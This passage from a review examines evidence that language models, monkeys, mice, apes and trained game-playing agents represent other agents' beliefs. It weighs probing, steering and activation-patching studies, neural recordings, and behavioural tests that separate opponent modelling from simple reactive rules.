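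The researchers repeated the tests of stated beliefs on three closed models: GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test. Their updates also departed from Bayes' rule more slowly, and they showed little preference for a particular letter. For GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing, the gap between stated beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in two-action games. A best response to its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of three-action games. The gap depends heavily on the model and the game. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they couldn't test whether decoded beliefs had also become more accurate or more influential.

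### Characters' beliefs in stories

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like the one about the barista and the swapped milk. Each story has a version in which the character sees the change and one in which they don't. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story.

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small language model. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could detect whether a statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at detecting whether a character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

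They then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the character's belief. The table shows how often Mistral was right in each version of a story, and how often it was right in both.

| Steering direction | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| The character believes the statement | 96% | 30% | 29% |
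| The statement is false | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| The character believes it, but it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with what was actually in the pitcher. Steering along the direction that decoded the character's belief did not change this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger representation of reality overrode it. Another possible reason is that the question offers two statements and a push towards "the character believes this" doesn't favour either, whereas a push along the direction that combines belief and reality favours the false one.

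The combined direction may therefore just make the model contradict reality. That can't be the whole explanation for Mistral, because the share of stories in which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, look more like a simple shift in answers. Steering raised its accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character didn't see the change, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when the character did. It got both versions right in 38% of stories, compared with 37% before. Both versions offer the same two answers, so a model that gets only one right has usually given the same answer to both. DeepSeek did this in about 46% of stories without steering and 61% with it. Steering made its answers less sensitive to what the character saw, even though its accuracy on false beliefs improved.

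Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, probes could decode whether a statement was true with 95% accuracy. Decoding what the character believed was harder, but accuracy improved with model size, reaching about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 60% in a Pythia model of similar size. Training the smaller models to follow instructions raised accuracy by as much as 29 points.

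Besides shuffling the labels, the researchers limited the probes to the few directions in which the activations varied most, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. But adding ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered accuracy on the character's belief, as did adding an unrelated statement from another story. Telling the model the character's initial belief raised it. The same changes hardly affected accuracy on what was true. In games, a probe for an opponent's belief may similarly fail when irrelevant details of the history change.

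Bortoletto and colleagues steered models with a contrastive vector, the average activations with the right answer minus the average activations with the wrong one. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, this raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for Zhu and colleagues' method. Bortoletto and colleagues describe the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective.

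But the vector may instead represent whether an answer is right, since that is the difference between the two sets of activations. Steering with it also improved the models' answers to control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while the barista makes coffee. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere, but a general push towards right answers would have the same effect. One could separate the two explanations by asking the models what the pitcher really contains when the barista has missed the swap. A vector for the barista's perspective should make these answers worse, while one for right answers should not.

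### Tracing how a model retrieves a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to explain how a model arrives at its answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B and wrote very simple stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person neither filled it nor saw anyone fill it. Llama answered correctly in more than 90% of cases.

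The researchers proposed that the model does this in several steps:

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the person and container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks of the person and container in the question to find the matching drink's mark, "first" or "second".
4. It uses that mark to look back at the drink and retrieve the word itself.

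The researchers tested each step by patching activations between stories. The test of the last step shows how specific their predictions were. In the original story, the right answer is coffee, which comes second. For the other story, they reversed the order of the people and containers and changed the drinks, so the right answer is tea, which comes first. They then copied the activations at the end of the other story's prompt into the original.

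If the activations already contain the word, the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the mark "first", it should look up the first drink of the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues found that patching at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

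Other stories state who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues patched from a story in which the person in the question can see the other person into one in which they can't. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only the sentence about who can see whom, or only the question and answer, had no effect. Patching both changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. This fits a process in which the model retrieves information from the earlier sentence when it processes the question, because patching only one of them leaves the two mismatched. The researchers could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves, but they suspect it is the mark of the person being watched.

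Tracing the steps in this way shows more than steering a direction does. Damage to the model or a general preference for one kind of answer can explain some effects of steering, but it is hard to see how either could produce "beer" so consistently at one set of layers and "tea" at another. The experiments also show what form the information takes at each stage, whereas a probe that decodes the right drink at the end of the prompt doesn't show whether the model has the word itself or only a pointer to it.

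However, the steps may not be specific to beliefs. When nobody can see anyone else, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", and a model could answer both in the same way. Nobody in these stories holds a false belief either, because no drink changes after someone pours it. The prompt also states that people form beliefs only from what they do or see. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also operates in the kind of story Zhu and colleagues used, where beliefs can be false. The step involving who can see whom is the closest to theory of mind, and they understand it least.

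### What stories lack

In a game, the model chooses moves that affect its own payoff, whereas in a story it only answers a question about someone else. The question also names the belief to be reported, so answering it requires the model to infer that belief, which choosing a move may not.

Most of these stories also include what a character saw, so the model doesn't have to infer the belief from behaviour. One task that Zhu and colleagues used does require this inference, because it describes what the character does next and asks what the character must have believed. Without steering, Mistral got both versions right in only 16% of those stories. Even in this task, the model's answers can't affect what happens in the story.

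Experiments on stories can therefore show that a model uses a representation of someone's belief to answer a question about it, but not that it uses one to choose a best response. Matrix games would allow a test like the one with beer and tea. Suppose that in one game the opponent mostly plays A and the model earns more by matching, so it plays A. In another, the opponent mostly plays B and the model earns more by choosing the opposite, so it also plays A. If a patch from the second game into the first transfers only an estimate of the opponent, the model should expect B and play B to match. If the patch transfers a planned action, the model should still play A.

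## Recording and disrupting brains during social games

Neuroscientists ask the same question about animals. They record neurons while an animal interacts with another, train a decoder (their usual term for a probe) to predict what the other animal will do, and sometimes disrupt the brain region to see whether behaviour changes. These methods are less precise than those available for artificial networks. Electrodes record from a tiny fraction of the brain, and electrical stimulation affects nearby neurons regardless of what information they carry.

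### Predicting an opponent's unseen choice

In *Neuronal Prediction of Opponent’s Behavior during Cooperative Social Interchange in Primates*, Haroush and Williams (2015) recorded single neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe, while pairs of rhesus macaques played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Harvard Medical School, the monkeys took turns choosing first and saw each other's choices only after both had chosen. If a neuron fired differently before that point depending on whether the opponent had cooperated or defected, the difference could not have been a response to seeing the opponent's choice.

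The researchers analysed 353 neurons. Medical News Today reports that about a quarter of them reflected the monkey's own choice and about a third reflected the opponent's. A decoder that combined the neurons' activity predicted the opponent's choice correctly in 79% of rounds and the monkey's own in 66%.

These two figures help to rule out the possibility that the decoder predicted the opponent's choice from neurons that encode only the monkey's own, which could work if the monkeys often made the same choice. If cooperation and defection are equally common, a decoder that is right about the monkey's own choice 66% of the time could be right about the opponent's at most 66% of the time in this way, even if the two choices always matched. Science News, in *Brain cells predict opponent’s move in game-playing monkeys*, gives a lower figure of 54.7% for the monkey's own choice, which would make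 this explanation even less plausible.

Haroush and Williams also changed the social setting. When the opponent was in another room, the monkeys cooperated only about as much as they did with a computer, and fewer neurons encoded the opponent's unseen choice. The signal therefore depends partly on whether the opponent is in the same room. This dependence doesn't show that the signal is an opponent model, because a computer's choices can be worth predicting too. The monkeys may have paid less attention to an opponent they couldn't see.

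Past outcomes are harder to rule out as an explanation. Haroush and Williams compared their decoder with others that predicted the opponent's choice from behaviour, and found that the neurons' predictions were nearly as accurate as possible. This is a better baseline than chance, and it suggests that the neurons contained most of the information available for predicting the choice. But a record of recent rounds would contain that information too, and Science News reports that the neurons also tracked the other monkey's previous choices. If an opponent repeats its last choice 79% of the time, a decoder can predict the next choice with 79% accuracy from a neuron that encodes only the last one.

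*Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, a 2021 review, uses "prediction" to mean neural activity that represents another individual's action before it happens. Activity that reflects a memory of the last round could fit that description even if the monkey has inferred nothing about the next one.

### Loss of a prediction or loss of a memory

Haroush and Williams then disrupted the region with electrical stimulation. Monkeys normally cooperated more after a round of mutual cooperation, but with stimulation they cooperated substantially less often after the opponent had cooperated. Stimulation did not affect their decisions when no net gain was possible, so it did not simply make them choose at random or favour one option throughout.

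Other researchers interpret this result in different ways. *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*, another 2021 review, treats it as evidence that the region has a fundamental role in predicting others' choices. Tian and Uchida (2015), in *Monkeys in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, write only that the predictive activity may be important in guiding play. In the commentary *Predicting the other in cooperative interactions*, Sanfey, Civai and Vavra suggest that the region's specific contribution is to process information about past events, because the stimulated monkeys seemed not to take the last round into account.

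The commentary's interpretation stays closer to the evidence. The effect depended on what the opponent had just done, which the monkey had seen, and not on what the opponent was about to do. An even simpler possibility is a reactive policy, in which the monkey tends to repeat choices that were well rewarded and makes no estimate of the opponent. Mutual cooperation gives the monkey a better reward than it would have received if the opponent had defected, so it would tend to cooperate again. Stimulation that interfered with its memory of the reward would then make it cooperate less.

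Best responses are also hard to demonstrate in the prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, defecting earns more reward whatever the opponent does, so a prediction is useful only if the current choice affects later rounds. The monkeys did react to choices they knew. In a control experiment, a monkey that saw the other defect also defected more than 90% of the time. When the choice was hidden, the monkeys cooperated substantially more often. Sanfey and colleagues ask why, given that the neurons predicted the hidden choice so well, and propose that the monkeys' uncertainty about their predictions may matter. Alternatively, the decoder may have extracted information that the monkeys weren't using in their decisions.

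An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting would help separate prediction from memory. A monkey that learns the pattern and cooperates when it expects cooperation will cooperate after the opponent defects, so stimulation that disrupts prediction should reduce cooperation in those rounds. If the monkey merely reciprocates the opponent's last move, it will cooperate after the opponent cooperates, and stimulation should reduce cooperation in those rounds instead.

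### A game of chicken

In *Neuronal Correlates of Strategic Cooperation in Monkeys*, Ong, Madlon-Kay and Platt (2021) used a game in which the best choice often depends on the other player. Two monkeys each control a car on a shared screen and choose to go straight or turn aside. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. If both turn aside, they push a bar together and each receives a bonus. Tokens on the screen show how much juice each outcome is worth.

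In one version, a monkey that goes straight earns 28 tokens if the other turns aside. A monkey that turns aside earns 13 tokens if the other does the same and 3 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the other monkey turns aside. Going straight is better when

28p > 13p + 3(1 − p),

which means p > 1/6. In a quarter of trials, however, the largest reward required both monkeys to turn aside, and turning aside was then better whatever the other did.

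Ong and colleagues fitted several models to the monkeys' choices. In the most successful one, the monkey estimates p from the payoffs:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁d)),

where d is how much more cooperation pays than going straight. After each trial, the monkey adjusts β₀ and β₁ in proportion to c − p, where c is 1 if the other monkey turned aside and 0 if it went straight. This model predicted the monkeys' choices better than one with a fixed estimate of the other player, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

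The researchers recorded 448 neurons in the middle of the superior temporal sulcus, an area known for its responses to faces and bodies, and 528 in the anterior cingulate gyrus. While the monkeys received their juice, the firing of about 20% of neurons in each area varied with the model's p. The firing of 38% of neurons in the temporal area and 20% in the cingulate area depended on whether the monkey had earned its juice through cooperation.

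To check whether these signals came from the sight of the other monkey, Ong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only trials in which the monkey did not look at the other during the reward period, and found the same pattern. They also showed the monkeys pictures outside the game and found that neurons selective for faces or bodies were no more likely than others to carry strategic information. Movement can't fully explain the signals either. One cingulate neuron fired differently depending on whether a monkey turned aside alone or both turned aside, although the monkey's own joystick movement was the same.

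These controls are good evidence that the neurons respond to more than faces and movements, but they do not establish an opponent model. The value of p comes from the payoffs on the screen and the other monkey's earlier choices, so a neuron that tracks either will also correlate with p. The researchers' analysis separated p from the payoff difference for the period when the tokens appeared. For the reward period, it accounted for the juice received but had no separate term for the payoffs on offer. The signal for cooperative rewards cannot be a prediction of the other monkey's choice in that trial, because it comes after both monkeys have chosen.

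The neurons carried similar strategic information whether the opponent was a live monkey, a computer, or a decoy monkey that sat opposite while a computer replayed earlier choices. In contrast, the signal that Haroush and Williams found weakened without a visible opponent. Ong and colleagues note that their monkeys also played similarly in all three conditions. If the monkeys use this information to earn juice, it should be similar across opponents, because the reward depends on what the opponent does and not on whether it is alive. The researchers didn't disrupt either area, so the study can't show that the monkeys' choices depended on these neurons.

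### Activity shared between two mice

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, imaged neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of two mice at once, instead of decoding a particular fact from one animal. They recorded each pair first with an opaque divider between the mice and then while the mice interacted freely.

Let X and Y be tables of the two animals' neural activity, with one row per neuron and one column per moment. After putting all neurons on the same scale, the researchers calculated how each neuron in one brain varied with each neuron in the other, and decomposed the result:

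XYᵀ = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ.

Each column of W_X is a pattern of activity in one brain, and the matching column of W_Y is the pattern in the other brain that varies with it most strongly. Δ gives the strength of each match. The researchers counted a pair of patterns as shared if their match was stronger than almost all the matches they got by shifting one recording in time. The remaining activity was unique to each animal.

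Inhibitory neurons shared about 30% of their variation across brains, compared with 5% for excitatory neurons. When the divider separated the mice, neither type had any significant shared patterns.

Shared activity does not require either animal to model the other. Suppose both brains respond to the same event S, with activity x = aS + e₁ in one and y = bS + e₂ in the other, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Then

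Cov(x, y) = ab · Var(S),

which is above zero whenever both respond in the same direction, even if neither mouse knows that the other exists. Shifting one recording in time removes this covariance, so the shift test cannot distinguish a common cause from a response to the other animal. The divider rules out events that reach both sides of it, such as noises in the room, but free interaction creates new common events. When one mouse attacks, both brains register a fight.

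Similar behaviour can have the same effect. In *Social context modulates multibrain broadband dynamics and functional brain-to-brain coupling*, mice that lived together tended to be active and inactive at the same times, partly because they huddled. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, found that brain activity changes over time in similar ways when different animals behave similarly. The problem also applies to *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), because models in conversation process much of the same text.

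Zhang, Phi and colleagues tested whether coordinated movement explained their result. They tracked the animals' postures and separated coordinated movements from uncoordinated ones. The partner's uncoordinated movements accounted for 20% of the shared activity that behaviour could explain. The mice's brains therefore carried information about what the other animal was doing, beyond what their own movements revealed. But the other animal's movements were visible, so this is not evidence that the brains estimated anything hidden.

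### Removing shared activity from artificial agents

The same researchers trained pairs of artificial agents, a chaser and an explorer, on a 10-by-10 grid. Both earned reward for visiting new tiles. The chaser also earned reward for colliding with the explorer, while the explorer had a reason to stay away. Each agent had a recurrent network with 256 units. The network received the agent's own position and, when the other agent was within a 7-by-7 field of view, the other agent's position.

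Shared activity appeared between these agents, and a decoder could detect from one agent's network whether the other was approaching or escaping. Agents with no reward for interacting had almost no shared activity even when they could see each other, so seeing the same things is not enough to produce it. However, the unrewarded agents had no reason to process the other's position. The comparison shows that reward made the networks respond to their partners, but the shared activity may still contain only what the agents could see, because two agents that see each other both receive the same two positions.

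Zhang, Phi and colleagues then removed the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's activations before the network chose an action:

h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h.

The columns of P are the ten directions, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own leaves h unchanged. The edit ablates all ten directions at once. After it, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away on average. Removing a similar amount of variation in random directions caused no significant decline, so the size of the edit cannot explain the effect.

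In *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, UCLA Health presents this as direct evidence that synchronized neural patterns cause social interaction. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the chaser needed something in those ten directions. No condition changed the timing between the two networks while leaving the chaser's information intact. Trained chasers also pursued a randomly moving agent, which had no trained network to synchronize with.

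Zhang and colleagues measured only collisions, time in view and distance after the edit. A chaser with the reactive policy "move towards the explorer when you see it" would do worse on all three if it lost the explorer's visible position, so that position may be all the chaser needed. The edit could also have damaged the chaser's movement in general. Counting how many new tiles the chaser still found would show whether its other abilities had survived.

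A better test would use moments when the explorer is out of view. The inputs that give its position are then all zeros, so the chaser can rely only on memory. A researcher could copy the chaser's memory from a game in which the explorer disappeared to the left into one in which it disappeared to the right. If the chaser then searched on the left, it would be acting on a remembered or estimated position. To show that the chaser also modelled the explorer's behaviour, the researcher would need to use explorers with different habits, such as turning left or right after they disappear, and check whether the chaser heads them off accordingly.

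In a later study, some of the same researchers trained mice to coordinate their actions within 0.75 seconds of each other. UCLA Health reports in *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that mice with stronger neural information about their partner cooperated better, and that inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex reduced cooperation. Disrupting cooperation-related units in artificial agents had a similar effect. But both the mice and the agents had learned to wait for their partners before acting, which requires noticing a partner's arrival but not predicting it.

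## Behavioural tests that separate modelling from reaction

Psychologists have debated since 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and most of their evidence comes from behaviour. Researchers can adapt many of the same tests to trained agents, but the main objection to the tests also applies there.

### The logical problem

Hare, Call and Tomasello had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for hidden food. The subordinate always saw where an experimenter put the food. The dominant sometimes saw too, and sometimes had its view blocked by a closed door. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not been watching. It also got the food more often when one dominant had watched but a different one came in to compete. Hare and colleagues took these results as evidence that chimpanzees understand what others have seen.

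Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reject this inference. They call the two dominants Joe and Mary. Joe was there and facing the food when the experimenter hid it, so he will probably go for it. Mary was absent, so she probably won't. A chimpanzee could follow this rule without any idea that Joe knows something. This objection, which philosophers call the logical problem, applies to every experiment of this kind. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so a chimpanzee that infers what Joe knows has to start from something visible, such as which way he was facing, and it could predict his behaviour from that alone.

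*Snipping or Editing?*, a philosophical paper on the debate, describes two causal chains that the philosopher Sober uses to compare the explanations. In one, the subordinate's belief about the dominant's behaviour leads to a belief about the dominant's mind, which leads to an action. In the other, the belief about behaviour leads directly to the action, and this shorter chain predicts the same choices. Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls won't help as long as each control relies on a visible difference for which the chimpanzee could have a rule.

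The three-card game has the same problem. An agent that always holds Q may face a tight opponent, which bets only with K, or a loose one, which always bets. The agent makes the same choices whether it infers which type it faces or just follows the rule "call until the opponent checks, then fold".

### Applying one's own experience to others

Povinelli and Vonk suggest a solution, adapted from an idea of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and finds that it can't see, then does the same with a blue bucket and finds that it can. Later it meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets, and can beg for food from either. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on how people with such buckets behave, because it has never seen anyone wear one. The colours must also be arbitrary, so that the buckets' appearance doesn't reveal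 which one can be seen through. Researchers call this a goggles test.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a version with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes watching an experimenter move objects behind a cloth barrier. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. The other 24 had a cloth that looked the same from a distance but was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same video. A man sees an ape-like character put an object in one of two boxes, and then hides behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. When the man returns, he reaches towards the middle, between the boxes, for six seconds. An eye tracker recorded which box each ape looked at during the reach.

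If an ape thinks the man couldn't see through the barrier, it should expect him to search the box where he last saw the object. Kano and colleagues scored this as

(time on that box − time on the other box) / (total time on both).

The score was above zero for apes with the opaque barrier (p = 0.019) and not significantly different from zero for the others (p = 0.42). The groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). However, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, and the groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). With two measures, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.025, so the difference between the groups is fairly weak evidence.

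In earlier goggles tests, chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through mask over one in an opaque mask, but they did choose the right screen when stealing food from a competitor.

Kano and colleagues acknowledge that even a clear success would have other possible explanations. The apes may have learned only that the barrier blocks a straight line between an eye and an object, and applied a rule that others search where the object was when they last had an unblocked line to it. Or they may have tracked where the man last encountered the object, without representing a belief. Kano and colleagues suggest testing for the second possibility with false beliefs about what an object is, rather than where it is.

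### One experiment or many

In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Halina (2015) argues that the logical problem affects all of science. If a theory uses something unobservable to connect two observations, one can always drop the unobservable part and keep a law that connects the observations directly. No single experiment, including a goggles test, can escape this, but a varied set of experiments can still count as evidence. Chimpanzees treat another individual as unable to see an object when that individual faces away from it, has its eyes closed or stands behind an opaque barrier. These situations share no visible feature that would explain the common response. Halina adds that supporters of behaviour rules invent a new rule after each result, so their account predicts nothing.

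In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes (2014) agrees that such rules are too easy to invent, but thinks researchers overlook simpler explanations based on what psychologists know about memory and attention. In an experiment by Bugnyar, a raven saw food hidden in two places, with a different rival visible each time. When the raven later faced one of the rivals, it usually went first to the food hidden in that rival's presence. It did not do this when a curtain had blocked the rival's view of the hiding place, even though the raven could see the rival through a window in the curtain.

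This looks like good evidence that ravens take a rival's view into account, but Heyes suggests that seeing a rival may simply remind the raven of where food was hidden when that rival was last visible. The curtain was missing when the raven came to retrieve the food, so the rival looked different and may have been a weaker reminder. To separate the explanations, Heyes proposes keeping the curtain but hiding the food where the rival can see it through the window. The raven's preference should return if it depends on the rival's view, but not if the curtain merely weakens the reminder.

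Researchers can know everything a trained agent has experienced, so they can reject any proposed rule that its training could not have produced.

### What a shown king should change

The tight and loose opponents make it possible to separate type inference from one common reactive policy. Suppose the two types are equally common. The agent holds Q, the opponent bets, the agent calls, and the opponent shows K. Both types always bet with K, and they hold it half the time, so

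P(bet and K | tight) = P(bet and K | loose) = 1/2.

The hand therefore gives no information about the opponent's type. The bet alone raises the chance that the opponent is loose from 1/2 to 2/3, but the K brings it back to 1/2. An agent that infers types should call the next bet just as often as before, even though it just lost two chips. An agent that repeats actions that won and changes those that lost will fold more often.

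The other two possible hands settle the type at once.

| Last hand | Agent's result | Chance the opponent is loose | Response to the next bet if the agent infers types | Response under win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, call, K shown | −2 chips | 1/2 | call | fold |
| Bet, call, J shown | +2 chips | 1 | call | call |
| Check, J shown | +1 chip | 0 | fold | call |

The check is as useful a test as the shown K, because the agent has just won a chip but should still become more cautious.

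An agent that folds more after its opponent shows a K may still have an opponent model, though a poor one. Suppose it tracks how often bets turn out to be honest but ignores that loose opponents bet more often. Before it has seen any cards, it will expect calling to gain nothing on average. After one K, it will put the chance of a tight opponent at 2/3 and fold. Folding more is therefore not evidence against an opponent model, although calling as before is evidence against a lose-shift rule.

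People also seem to track their opponents' actions more than their own rewards. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* compared several explanations of how people play variants of rock-paper-scissors. Across nine versions of the experiment, the best explanation was that players track how often the opponent chooses each action. Explanations based on the player's rewards, alone or combined with these frequencies, did worse. The evidence was stronger for games against computers than for games against people.

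The rule "call until the opponent checks" still passes every test in the table above. Ruling it out requires a different kind of change to the game. The table below lists five possible changes.

| Change | What a pass excludes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same current view, different histories | a policy without memory | a rule about past events |
| Same history, new payoffs | a stored action | an abstract rule that works in both games |
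| An opponent not used in training | recognition of individual opponents | a fixed policy that suits most opponents |
| An opponent with a false belief | prediction from the true state of the game | a rule about where others last looked |
| An opponent hidden from view | a policy that ignores the opponent, if hiding it changes play | a reaction to the opponent's visible position |

### Different histories and new payoffs

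*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a test in which a person sits on a stool and feeds a chimpanzee, then stands up and turns towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzee usually rushes to that bucket. If a walkie-talkie has just sounded from the same direction, the chimpanzee stays where it is for longer, presumably because it expects the person to fetch the walkie-talkie. Since the person's movement is the same in both cases, the chimpanzee's response must depend on what happened before it. However, a chimpanzee could respond the same way by following a rule that people go towards sudden noises.

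Changing the payoffs can separate an estimate of the opponent from a stored action. With a bet of s chips, calling with Q instead of folding is worth

(2 + s)·P(J) − s·P(K).

The expected value of calling with Q is 3·P(J) − P(K) for a one-chip bet and 5·P(J) − 3·P(K) for a three-chip bet. The three-chip value is −1/3 against an opponent of unknown type and +1 against a known loose one. The researcher can also reverse the ranking so that the lower card wins. Q then beats K, so an agent that used to fold to tight opponents should call them.

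| What the history shows | Usual game | Three-chip bet | Lower card wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No J yet | call | fold | call |
| The opponent bet with J (loose) | call | call | call |
| The opponent checked with J (tight) | fold | fold | call |

An agent that calls until the opponent checks will make the choices in the "usual game" column in all three games. It will choose wrongly against unknown opponents when the bet is three chips, and against tight opponents when the lower card wins.

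For this test to work, the opponents must keep their habits in the new games, and the agent must receive the payoffs as input. The combination of opponent and payoffs must also be new to the agent, since an agent trained on all three games could learn a separate rule for each. An agent that fails only with the three-chip bet may have a coarse opponent model that distinguishes tight opponents from all others, which was all it needed in the usual game.

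In *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games*, Guennouni and Speekenbrink had people play different games against the same computer opponent, which reasoned a limited number of steps ahead. People carried over what they had learned about the opponent to new games.

Such transfer shows that people learn more than a habit such as "play scissors after rock", but not necessarily that they model the opponent's reasoning. Suppose the opponent always expects the player to repeat the last move and plays whatever beats it. After playing rock, the player should expect paper and choose scissors. Someone who understands the opponent can do the same in a game with different moves, but so can someone who has learned the rule "play the move that your last move beats", which doesn't mention the opponent.

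### Unfamiliar opponents

An agent that recognises individual opponents may fail when it meets a new one. Matiisen and colleagues tested for this with fixed partners, and researchers now routinely test agents with partners they did not train with. But an agent can score well with new partners without adapting to them.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then learns the true number. Each Alice has her own code, so Bob has to work it out as they play.

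If every one-to-one code is equally likely and Alice always sends a signal, a Bob who ignores past rounds would guess correctly a quarter of the time and lose half a point per guess on average, so he does best to pass every time and score 0. A Bob who remembers the revealed numbers needs about three rounds to learn the code and can then score in every remaining round, for a total of about 13 points. A high score therefore requires Bob to remember something about this particular Alice.

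Training for reward did not reliably teach agents to adapt to their partners. Ni and colleagues trained a single agent with many partners. As the number of partners grew, the agent fell further behind a system that explicitly infers the partner's intentions and picks a suitable policy. They conclude that the single agent settles into a fixed policy that suits partners in general.

They found a similar difference in Overcooked, where their system matched or beat a single agent in six of seven kitchens when both cooks could see everything. The designers built partner inference into this system, so its success is not evidence that this inference emerges from reward. The result does show that agents can perform reasonably well with new partners while missing much of the benefit of adapting to them.

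*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against familiar and new opponents in Kuhn's poker, a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game. Their agent has separate modules trained to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. It generally matched or beat the alternatives against both kinds of opponent, but every method tended to do worse against new ones.

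The agent without opponent modelling also has no memory, whereas the modules are recurrent, so some of their advantage may come from memory alone. A recurrent agent without the prediction tasks would be a better baseline.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the opponent. The probe did better on the trained modules than on an untrained recurrent network, where it was close to chance in poker. It was tested on new games with the same opponents, so it may only have learned to tell those individuals apart. A researcher could instead train the probe to predict bluffing rates, test it on new opponents, and check whether the agent's calls change with the predicted rate.

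### What another agent can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) turned the chimpanzee experiment into a task for artificial agents. A subordinate agent moves around a grid with a piece of food and a dominant agent. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see it and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. The best agent ate the food in 93.38% of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it shouldn't have eaten it.

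The task contains no obstacles, and the dominant has a 180-degree field of view. Whether it sees the food therefore depends only on whether the food is in front of it. If f is the position of the food, d that of the dominant and u the direction it faces, the food is in view when

(f − d)·u > 0.

The subordinate can see all three quantities at some point in the episode, so it can solve the task by computing their product, without representing sight as something the dominant has. Linear probes could detect whether the dominant saw the food, most accurately in the middle and later layers. But that fact follows from visible positions, so it is not a hidden property that the agent inferred from the dominant's behaviour.

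Labash and colleagues claim only "level 0" perspective taking for their agents, because the agents needed thousands of training episodes on the same task, while children and chimpanzees solve simple perspective-taking tasks without training. They also tested the agents on all possible starting positions, including those used in training.

Two additions would make the test much harder to pass with a geometric rule. First, the researcher could put an opaque screen between the dominant and the food. An agent that relies only on the direction the dominant faces would ignore the screen. Second, the researcher could run a goggles test with a red screen and a blue screen, choosing at random in each episode which one blocks the view. The subordinate would first try looking through both screens, then decide whether to take food that the dominant is facing from behind one of them.

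A false-belief version would need a dominant that walks to wherever it last saw the food. Suppose the food moves from left to right, and the dominant sees the move in only some episodes. The dominant then turns away in every episode, so the final scene looks the same. If the dominant missed the move, it will go left and the subordinate can safely take the food on the right. If the dominant saw the move, it will go right and the subordinate should stay away. A subordinate that predicts the dominant's path from where the food really is will stay away in both cases.

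Labash and colleagues note that an earlier network by Rabinowitz and colleagues passed some theory-of-mind tests but only observed other agents and predicted what they would do. Because it took no actions itself, those tests could not show whether it would use its predictions to choose well.

### Hiding the opponent

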